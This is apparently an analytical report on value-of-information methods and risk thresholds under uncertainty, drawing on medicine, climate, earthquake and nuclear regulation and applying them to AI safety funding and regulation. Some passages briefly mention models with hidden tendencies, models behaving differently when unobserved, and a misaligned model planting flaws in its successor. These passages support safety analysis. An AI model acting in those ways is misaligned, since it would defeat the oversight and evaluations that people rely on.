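Researchers in health-technology assessment, who study which treatments are worth paying for, have long used these methods. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, tried them on nine proposals at SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. They estimated how much a trial's results would improve treatment for an average patient, then multiplied this by the number of patients likely to face the same choice over ten years. The resulting values ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion.

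SWOG's review committee scored each proposal before and after seeing these figures. Eight of the nine scores changed, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The proposals with the highest and lowest calculated values ended up tied for the worst score. The calculation didn't determine the scores, and the committee may have had good reasons for this, since it also considered scientific strength and feasibility.

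Carlson and colleagues found that cancer specialists struggled to state how uncertain they currently were, which is the method's first input. To limit optimism, the researchers surveyed the whole disease committee instead of only the people proposing the trial, and showed its members how often past trials had succeeded. Trials for rare cancers looked poor because few patients would benefit, so the researchers added a value per patient. A minority of investigators resisted the method throughout.

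The negative values came mostly from expensive drugs that cost more than their expected health benefits were worth. In the formulas above, information never has a negative value, because a decision-maker can ignore it. But it can do harm if people respond badly, for instance by adopting a treatment that isn't worth its cost. A favorable safety test could do similar harm if a company took it as permission to remove safeguards it still needed.

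Few research organizations make such calculations. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* reviewed 78 studies of how people set research priorities and found that only six used quantitative methods such as value of information. Without these methods, it can be hard to decide that a question needs no more research. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, which advises researchers who study how to run trials, added a value-of-information criterion in 2026 because its five existing criteria would rarely have led anyone to decide against another study.

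Climate observation offers a case in which the analysts separated chance from missing knowledge. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, estimated the value of CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission that would measure the climate more accurately. (Roger Cooke also developed the classical model for weighting experts.) The uncertainty in a measured warming trend comes partly from natural fluctuations and partly from errors in the instruments and their orbits:

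variance of the trend = 12 × (natural variability + calibration error + orbit error) / years³

Each term in the brackets also accounts for how long its fluctuations last. A better satellite reduces only the last two terms. Suppose natural variability makes up half of the sum and existing satellites would need 30 years to establish a trend. Even a perfect satellite would need about 24 years, because the required time falls only with the cube root of the sum.

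Cooke and Golub's team assumed that governments would change course once they were 95% sure that the world was warming by at least 0.2 °C a decade, and would then choose the best of four emissions paths. With CLARREO, governments would reach that certainty sooner. The team put the benefit at $9 trillion with a discount rate of 3%, meaning that a benefit counts for about 3% less with each year of delay. The benefit was $16.7 trillion at 2.5% and $1.07 trillion at 5%, so the choice of discount rate, which is contested, changed the result by a factor of almost 16. An earlier estimate, in *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems*, ranged from $2 trillion to $30 trillion depending on the details of the decision.

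The most fragile assumption is that governments would act. If they ignored the warning, the data would be worth nothing by this calculation. The team also assumed that other scientists would greatly reduce the uncertainty about the effect of airborne particles by 2020. Such calculations can be useful for comparing studies even when the totals are unreliable. *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (2020) compared two observing systems and predicted that better measurements of how clouds affect the planet's heat would be worth more than better measurements of temperature alone.

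### Which AI questions to study first

The closest equivalent for AI risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 24 experts and forecasters and turned their ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

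McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information", but it measures the expected change in a belief, not the improvement in a decision. A finding that moved the company in the example from 10% to either 7% or 13% would be informative, but safeguards would remain the best choice. A smaller shift, from 7% to either 5% or 9%, could change the company's choice. The highest-scoring question was whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffectual, which no funder can pay to answer. It scored 6.3% on a scale where 100% would settle the matter. This result is more useful for deciding what to watch for than for choosing grants.

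Funders and researchers rank unknowns in other ways. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 in technical AI safety research. They rated how much solving an area's problems would reduce severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey ranked areas by the product of these two ratings. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Many of the ratings came from only three or four people, so small differences in rank mean little.

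Schmidt Sciences' 2026 funding agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, also prioritizes forecasting how AI goes wrong and evaluations that predict behavior in real use. It covers how to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in tests, and how to communicate uncertainty about safety to decision-makers. But it puts more emphasis on what happens inside models, such as how training shapes their goals. The experts in the survey rated some of that work highly important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. According to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, Schmidt Sciences' grants run for one to three years and come in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to $5 million or more. If the experts are right, this research will need many such grants or a larger program.

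Other funders use similar criteria. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for technical work. The organization has since become Coefficient Giving. Its technical safety team assesses possible grants by importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by the research training program MATS.

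These criteria work well for research into solutions, where the value is roughly the chance of success times the benefit, but less well for evaluations, which reduce harm only if someone acts on the result. A company that intends to keep its strongest biological safeguards regardless of the result would gain little from another test of whether its model helps novices. The same test might matter a great deal to a legislature considering a DNA screening law. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore recommends starting with the decision and designing the evaluation to inform it. If the worry is that AI will discover new software flaws, a test in which the model exploits a known flaw to find hidden text measures the wrong skill.

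Coefficient Giving applied a similar standard to forecasts when its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting asked for "action-guiding" questions. It noted that a candidate's chance of winning an election could rise from 45% to 60% without giving most people a reason to act differently. In February 2026, the organization announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) offers businesses an explicit rule against running a trial of an AI system if the information would be worth less than the trial costs, unless there is another stated reason to run it.

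Some open problems don't need research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems by whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people fail to apply what they already agree on. A research grant could help with scientific disagreement, but where companies aren't applying an agreed method, the money would do more good paying for auditors or enforcement.

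### Whether findings arrive in time

Carlson and colleagues assumed that a cancer trial's results would stay relevant for ten years. Findings about a particular AI model may last only months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, and METR's more recent estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Over a two-year grant, task length would grow about elevenfold at the slowest of these rates and a hundredfold at the fastest.

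Findings from a fast study can also be used too late if nobody is ready to act on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company whose evaluators produced findings every two weeks, while its engineers changed the working product only three times in five months. More frequent tests would probably have added little. The company might have done better to spend the money fixing problems the evaluators had already found, although it may have chosen to save its changes for a few large releases.

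Funders can look for answers that will outlast current models. Two examples are whether DNA sellers can spot a dangerous order and how often criminals who have a tool use it, since neither depends on which model is newest. Methods can last too. If the test from the earlier example cost 100 to develop, it would be a bad investment for one release, where it is worth 30, but a good one if it worked equally well on the next ten models.

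The same reasoning can favor research that will probably fail. A program with a 20% chance of producing a nearly perfect way to detect danger would be worth about 11 for a single model, but about 108 over ten models. If the program took three years, the company would have to decide about today's model without its results, and the method would have to work on models far more capable than those the researchers had studied.

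### Research by AI systems

AI can make some studies faster or cheaper. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems in automated chemistry laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold, and that AI may have cut the work of screening scientific literature by about 60% in some settings. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could make their method cheaper by helping to write or filter the questions.

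If AI cuts the cost of a study from 40 to 5, a study whose results are worth 30 becomes worth running. Funders could also pay for many cheap attempts instead of choosing a few carefully. But this works best when researchers can score each attempt, and many of the most important unknowns, such as whether a model behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched, have no reliable score yet. AI also can't shorten some studies, such as a trial in which novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory.

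Suppose a funder receives research proposals in pairs, with one worth 30 and the other worth 10, and can pay for only one of each pair. Choosing at random averages 20. A judge, human or AI, who picks the better proposal 60% of the time averages 22, and one who does so 75% of the time averages 25. The funder could measure a judge's accuracy by paying for both proposals in a few pairs and comparing the results, though that might take several years.

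### Side effects, easy questions and missing ones

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer. Studies of how abilities emerge with scale, the survey's top choice, could help companies build stronger models, and better capability elicitation shows everyone how to get more out of existing ones. A funder can subtract the expected harm from a study's value. If a study worth 30 also added a 2% chance of a loss of 1,000 elsewhere, its value would drop to 10, and at 3% to zero. Coefficient Giving considered this risk for its forecasting grants and judged the net effect more likely to be good, partly because the sums were small and the projects didn't aim to improve the underlying models. Such judgments are hard to check, and people who want to do the research have a reason to make them favorably.

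Another objection is that funders prefer questions with measurable answers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that asking about progress within two years puts slower research at a disadvantage, and they list the eight areas that experts considered highly important but too hard at that scale. Calculating the value of information partly corrects for this, because a funder can work out what an answer would be worth before knowing how to find it. The funder still has to guess the chance of finding it, and a confident proposal for a small study will often look better than a proposal that is honest about how uncertain a difficult study is. A funder could keep separate budgets for small and difficult studies so that they don't compete directly.

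Structural uncertainty is the hardest problem, because the calculation covers only the unknowns the analyst has listed. In their workshop report on AI risk models, Krystal Jackson and colleagues note that people dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers. In the release example, perfect knowledge appeared to be worth 54. Suppose there is also a 3% chance of a different danger that nobody has thought of and the safeguards don't address. It adds 30 to the expected loss, but the 54 doesn't include any value from looking for it.

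Funders can set aside part of their budget for open-ended searches, such as audits, incident reporting and attempts by outsiders to break a system. They can judge these searches by how many new problems turn up, instead of asking beforehand for an estimate of what each will find. A routine audit might have led a funder to the gap in Anthropic's biological and chemical filter, which no list of open questions would have done.

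## Setting risk thresholds under each kind of uncertainty

Regulators and companies often have to act before researchers have answered the important questions, and many compare a risk estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is uncertain, they first have to choose which number to compare.

### Two estimates that average 0.8%

Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance that an AI system causes a serious accident, and two systems each have an estimated chance of 0.8%. The analysts know System C well and are nearly sure that its chance is between 0.7% and 0.9%. They know much less about System D. They describe its chance with a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values:

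mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

95th percentile = median × e^(1.645σ)

Here σ measures how wide the curve is. With a median of 0.3% and a σ of 1.4, the mean is 0.8% and the 95th percentile is 3%.

| Number compared with the 1% limit | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 85th percentile | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 95th percentile | 0.9% | 3.0% |

A rule based on the mean allows both systems. A rule based on the 85th or 95th percentile allows only System C, because there is about a 20% probability that System D's true chance is above the limit.

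For a single user over a single year, the two systems are equally risky. They differ when many users depend on the same unknown fact. If 1,000 hospitals installed System C, and the chance of an accident applied to each hospital separately, they would have about eight accidents a year, give or take three. With System D, they would more likely have about three, but would have a 5% probability of about 30 or more. A health service that could cope with eight accidents but not 30 should prefer System C.

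### The dispute over earthquake hazard

Earthquake engineers use logic trees that produce a range of hazard estimates, but an engineer designing a building needs one. In 2005, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favored using a percentile. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that the mean is always preferable if a decision requires a single number. They pointed out that safety goals and cost-benefit analysis already rely on the mean.

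Analysts can add means, which is one advantage over medians. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, warned nuclear engineers that they could not correctly add the medians of different accident risks to get a total. If a plant faced two independent dangers, each with System D's distribution, the medians would add up to 0.6%, but the median of the total would be about 0.85%. The means would add up to 1.6%, the correct mean of the total. A government that wants to limit the combined risk from several AI companies needs figures it can add.

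Abrahamson and Bommer objected that the level of caution implied by the mean varies. For System D, the mean falls at the 76th percentile. If σ were 3, it would fall at the 93rd, because a few extreme possibilities would dominate the average. Choosing a percentile at least makes the regulator's level of caution explicit.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), use coins to explain the dispute. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80%. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is tossed every time, the long-run share will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues think a logic tree resembles the second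 case, since the ground under a building does not change from year to year. They prefer to report the whole distribution, and if someone insists on one number, they consider the mean no more legitimate than the median.

The coin example does not determine which number to use as a limit. For a bet on the next toss, 54% is the right probability for both coins. The distribution matters to someone whose outcome depends on a thousand tosses of the same coin, like the health service with its thousand hospitals.

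Percentile rules also have a serious weakness, because they ignore everything above the chosen percentile. Suppose an AI model has a 4% chance of being certain to cause a disaster and a 96% chance of being harmless. The mean risk is 4%, four times the 1% limit, but the 95th percentile is zero, so the model passes. Many worries about hidden tendencies in AI have roughly this form, and a rule based on the mean is safer for them.

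Others have proposed alternatives to both rules. *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), by Bommer and Frank Scherbaum, suggests fixing the probability and averaging the strength of shaking instead. If one theory puts the once-in-10,000-years shaking at 0.2 g and an equally credible one puts it at 0.6 g (where g is the acceleration due to gravity), the engineer would design for 0.4 g. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, notes that nearly everyone uses the mean in practice, and that those who use a percentile usually take the 85th or 90th. He objects that both rules require experts to give precise weights to rival models when they often have only a rough sense of which is better. He would instead extend Bradley, Helgeson and Hill's approach, in which higher stakes call for higher confidence.

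### What nuclear regulators do

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses means, but it does not rely on them alone. When the owner of a plant wants to change how it operates, the commission looks at how much the change would add to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core:

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the commission treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without asking for the plant's total risk |
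| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total risk is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The commission calls the lines between these categories "intentionally blurry", and examines a request more closely as its numbers approach a line. The rule is stricter for changes that owners may approve themselves. If an owner's figures exceed the guidelines, the owner cannot treat the guidelines as met and has to ask the commission. AI companies mostly judge their own models, so the same reasoning would support firm limits for them, with exceptions only after an outsider has reviewed the case.

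The owner compares these limits with the mean of a distribution that includes uncertainty about failure rates and other inputs. NRC guidance on uncertainty describes the risk model itself as a description of random events, so the calculation already includes chance. The commission does not think a mean can deal adequately with structural uncertainty, so the owner must repeat the analysis under other reasonable assumptions and show that the result generally stays in the same category. An assumption is reasonable if experts broadly accept it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the one it replaces. This prevents critics from demanding endless checks, but it also excludes ideas that most experts have wrongly dismissed.

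When an analysis leaves out a type of accident, the owner can extend the analysis, accept stricter limits, or argue that the omission would not affect the decision. The owner can also redesign the change so that the unknown no longer matters. Similarly, an AI company unsure about its model's skill in virology could block questions about virology.

The commission has also moved from medians to means for earthquakes. Its earlier approach derived a reference probability from median estimates at 29 sites. NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) instead sets a target of 1 in 100,000 for the mean yearly chance that an earthquake starts to permanently deform important parts of a plant.

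Besides meeting numerical limits, nuclear reactor owners must keep several barriers against the release of radiation, and backup systems that a single cause is unlikely to disable. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including aviation and finance, combine fixed guarantees with probability estimates in this way. AI developers can offer few such guarantees because they cannot fully explain how their models work, so the choice of a numerical rule matters more for AI than for reactors.

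### Rules that punish candor

A percentile rule gives analysts a reason to hide what they do not know. Suppose three analysts agree that the median risk is 0.3% but differ in how much ignorance they admit:

| Analyst | σ | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Candid | 1.4 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| More candid | 1.6 | 1.1% | 4.2% |

With a 1% limit, the overconfident analyst passes under either rule. The candid one passes only if the rule uses the mean, and the most candid one fails under both. A rule that uses the mean therefore also penalizes candor, though less severely. Jon Ake of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and his co-authors say that earthquake analysts who fail to account for what they do not know may get the mean itself wrong.

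A mean rule's main fault is that it hides ignorance from everyone else. Systems C and D both appear in the records as "0.8%, approved". The National Research Council agreed with the White House budget office that single estimates of risk are sometimes misleading and that agencies should give a range of plausible values, though it found the word "plausible" hard to define. A regulator could decide by the mean and still require the company to publish the range.

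The two rules also give developers different incentives to do research. Suppose a study would reveal System D's true chance of an accident. The percentile rule bans the system, and the study has about an 80% chance of getting it approved. The mean rule already allows the system, and the study has about a 20% chance of getting it banned. A developer who cares only about sales would pay for the study under the percentile rule and avoid it under the mean rule. This is a strong argument for percentile rules when the uncertainty is reducible. The argument fails if no one knows how to do the study, because the rule then bans systems for being poorly understood without leading to research that would change that.

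Regulators could reduce the temptation to report narrow ranges by having outside experts set the ranges and giving those experts test questions, as Cooke's classical model does. They should also choose the rule for comparing a range with the threshold before anyone produces an estimate. Otherwise a company with a wide range could argue for the mean, and its opponents for the 95th percentile, once each saw which one suited them. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organization already sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then compares its results with them.

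### When waiting is worth its cost

A regulator who dislikes both answers can postpone the decision. In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development can't be undone, but land left wild can still be developed later. They showed that when people expect to learn more about the land's value, keeping it wild has an extra benefit that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. This holds even for someone with no particular dislike of risk.

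The same argument applies to publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a model would bring 20 units of benefit a year for two years, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause 300 units of harm. Publishing it now is worth 40 − 30 = 10 units on average, so a simple comparison favors publication. The company could also wait a year, or spend the first year offering the model only through its own servers, where a dangerous model would do 60 units of harm before the company withdrew it.

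| Choice | If a study reveals the truth within a year | If the year teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then publish unless the model is dangerous | 18 | −10 |
| Offer it through the company's servers for a year, then publish unless it is dangerous | 32 | 4 |

With a good study, waiting is better than publishing now because it avoids the harm in the one case out of ten where the model is dangerous. The third choice is better still because the company can reverse it. If the company learns nothing during the year, publishing now is the best of the three, since waiting gives up half the benefit without reducing the danger.

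Most studies reveal only part of the truth. In this example, waiting is better than publishing now only if the study would catch at least 71% of dangerous models, assuming it never gives a false alarm. The usual tests for a hidden tendency, described earlier, catch 10% of cases, so they would not justify a year's wait. The new inspection method catches 90%, so it would justify the wait if it were ready within the year.

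The right-hand column also applies if the 10% is inherent randomness. The company can still lower the expected harm by limiting access or improving its safeguards. Halving the damage would raise the value of publishing now from 10 to 25. In this case, a delay helps only if someone uses it to build defenses.

Arrow and Fisher's argument has two limits that matter for AI. People sometimes learn only by doing, and a company that doesn't release its model may never find out how criminals would try to misuse it. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help doctors find a treatment, some patients will die during the wait. The argument favors keeping options open, so a decision-maker has to check which choice does that.

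### The safety margin in the European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring companies to allow for uncertainty. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must set criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin, which has to take account of limitations and uncertainties in three areas:

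- the sources of the risk, for example improvements in a model's abilities after its assessment
- the assessment itself, for example weak capability elicitation or the poor accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- the safeguards, which people might get around or switch off

A company must also describe the margin when it explains to regulators why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. This information is useful, and much of it belongs in an uncertainty label. But the code doesn't require companies to identify which uncertainties research could reduce, and it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. It allows companies to express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. As Jackson and colleagues point out in their report on AI risk models, the code calls for "state of the art"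 methods without defining them, and experts do not agree on what those are.

The form of the safety margin matters as much as its size. If a company halved its limit from 1% to 0.5%, the mean risk estimates for Systems C and D would both exceed it, even though the analysts know System C's risk almost exactly. A percentile rule sets a larger margin when analysts know less about the risk, and almost none when they know it almost exactly.

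Companies can also add too many safety margins. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* warns that combining several cautious inputs can produce a "ridiculously unrealistic" result without the analyst noticing, and that too much caution can harm safety, just as too little can. Suppose a risk is the product of four independent lognormal factors, and the 95th percentile of each is twice its median. An analyst who multiplies the four 95th percentiles gets a risk 16 times the median, but the true 95th percentile is only four times the median. A company that builds caution into its tests, its threat estimates and its assessment of its safeguards could make the same mistake. It should instead apply one margin at the end and say how large it is.

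*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends that assessors use broad bands, such as 0.1% to 1%, instead of precise probabilities, and leave an ample buffer for dangers nobody has thought of. Bands avoid false precision, but a single band can hide as much as a mean does. For example, the average for System D falls between 0.1% and 1%, but its plausible values extend into the bands above and below. An assessor could report the probability of each band instead of choosing one.

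### What companies do when they cannot rule out a danger

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds, but they still have to decide which value in an uncertain result to act on. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. If a company required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, this result would trigger them only if the company used the top of the interval instead of the best estimate.

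Anthropic chose the second kind of rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this, and said it might relax the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. OpenAI made a similar decision that July about the biological abilities of its ChatGPT agent.

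This was a sensible way to treat a reducible uncertainty. The protections were a small burden compared with the harm of a biological attack, and Anthropic could keep testing and remove them later. It also didn't have to delay the release for a large trial. But "could not rule out" might mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance that the model had the ability, so outsiders can't judge whether the protections were proportionate to the risk.

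The rule also becomes harder to keep as models improve. A company can add filters when it is unsure, but stopping development whenever it is unsure would be very expensive, particularly if its rivals carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers of a statement critical of the company cited this decision. The change shows how hard it is to tie the most expensive response to the weakest evidence. A company is more likely to keep a promise to run a specific study by a set date, and outsiders can check whether it did.

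### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes material, so the choice between means and percentiles doesn't arise. It also doesn't require developers to state how uncertain their assessments are. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A developer who published a low estimate while concealing a very wide range might conceivably break this rule, but labeling the estimate would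 make it much clearer whether they had.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duties are to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). None of these duties specifically requires companies to state uncertainty, but the Illinois audits could still help because an auditor can ask how a company chose its ranges and what it has done about the unknowns it listed the year before.

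### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

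Arrow and Fisher's argument gives some support to a wait at this point. If a misaligned model helps to design its successor, it may introduce flaws that are hard to find and remove later, whereas a company that waits can still go ahead. How much the wait is worth depends on what people can learn in 60 to 90 days:

| Study | Approximate time | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard evaluation | One to two weeks at least | Yes |
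| A trial like Active Site's, with novices in a laboratory | Eight weeks, plus recruitment and analysis | Only if the organizers had prepared it in advance |
| A new set of very long software tasks | About a year | No |
| A reliable method of finding hidden tendencies | Unknown | No |

The waiting period is long enough for careful testing with existing methods but too short to develop new ones, which are probably needed to resolve the greatest doubts about misalignment. Companies could partly solve this by developing methods continuously and using the wait only to apply them. The wait would also give evaluators more time to improve their tools and prompts. It could give engineers time to strengthen monitoring, which would help even against risks that depend on chance.

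The faster AI progresses, the more a company would lose by waiting. If time horizons continued to double every 3.6 months, they would grow by about 50% in 60 days and 80% in 90. A company that waited while a foreign rival did not could fall behind by that much with each new generation. If every leading company waited, their relative positions would change little, which is a good reason to make the rule a law instead of a company policy.

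David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand a three-month delay more easily than a new one. But the wait would apply only to much stronger models, which few new companies can build, and lawmakers could have a public body write the tests. Critics on the opposite side doubt Anthropic itself. The statement that cited its February decision also said that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. That is a reason to have outsiders judge the results of the wait, but it is not an argument against waiting.

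A better version would state what the company has to find out and what happens if it doesn't. If the law set only a fixed waiting period, a company could do nothing for 90 days and then proceed. But without a time limit, a regulator could keep asking for more evidence about a question that no available study can answer. The law could let the company go ahead after 90 days only if it has completed the named tests, and let the government extend the wait once if test results give a specific reason for concern.

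### What a label should change

A regulator could set different limits for each label, for example 1% for inherent randomness and 0.5% for reducible uncertainty. The stricter limit would reflect the danger that one shared mistake causes many accidents. But the victims of an accident are no better off if its cause was chance, and companies would have a strong reason to choose whichever label came with the looser limit. They would often succeed, because the label depends partly on the analyst's model. A regulator worried about many accidents at once can address that directly with a second limit, such as no more than a 5% probability of over 20 accidents a year. In the hospital example, System C would pass this test and System D would fail it, however their uncertainty was labeled.

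There is a better case for letting the label affect the burden of proof. According to the NRC, nuclear engineers sorting a plant's parts by importance generally treat a part as highly important to safety unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't. This works because the plant's owner can do the tests. An AI developer is also in the best position to find out what its own model can do, so it should have to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability before leaving out safeguards. The developer can't show that no outsider will ever attempt an attack, so demanding proof of that would amount to a ban. For that part of the risk, it would be fairer to require evidence about the rate of attempts and safeguards that work when one occurs.

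Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. Zanetti's proposal suggests a compromise in which a company might need only moderate confidence that the risk is below the limit to run a small trial it can stop, but high confidence to publish model weights it can't recall. The label would help by showing who could run the missing study and how long it would take.

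Labels should have the most influence on what happens after a decision. Suppose a regulator uses the mean and approves both System C and System D. Little is left to learn about System C, so she should focus on how many hospitals use it, how good its safeguards are, and how they plan to respond to an accident. For System D, she should start with a few hospitals, require a study, and have the approval end on a set date unless the results support it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission follows a similar principle, accepting broad changes over a short period when uncertainty is low and expecting a slower, phased approach when it is higher.

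A phased approach reduces ignorance only if someone measures events that are common enough to show which risk estimate is right. Suppose ten hospitals use System D for a year. If its true chance of an accident is 3% per hospital, there is a 74% chance that none of them has one. If the true chance is 0.3%, that chance is 97%. A year without accidents would therefore be weak evidence about which is correct. But if near misses are 100 times as common as accidents, the hospitals should record about 30 in the first case and three in the second. The commission asks for this kind of monitoring, which can detect a problem long before it harms the public. For an AI model, the near misses might be dangerous requests that one safeguard missed and the next stopped.
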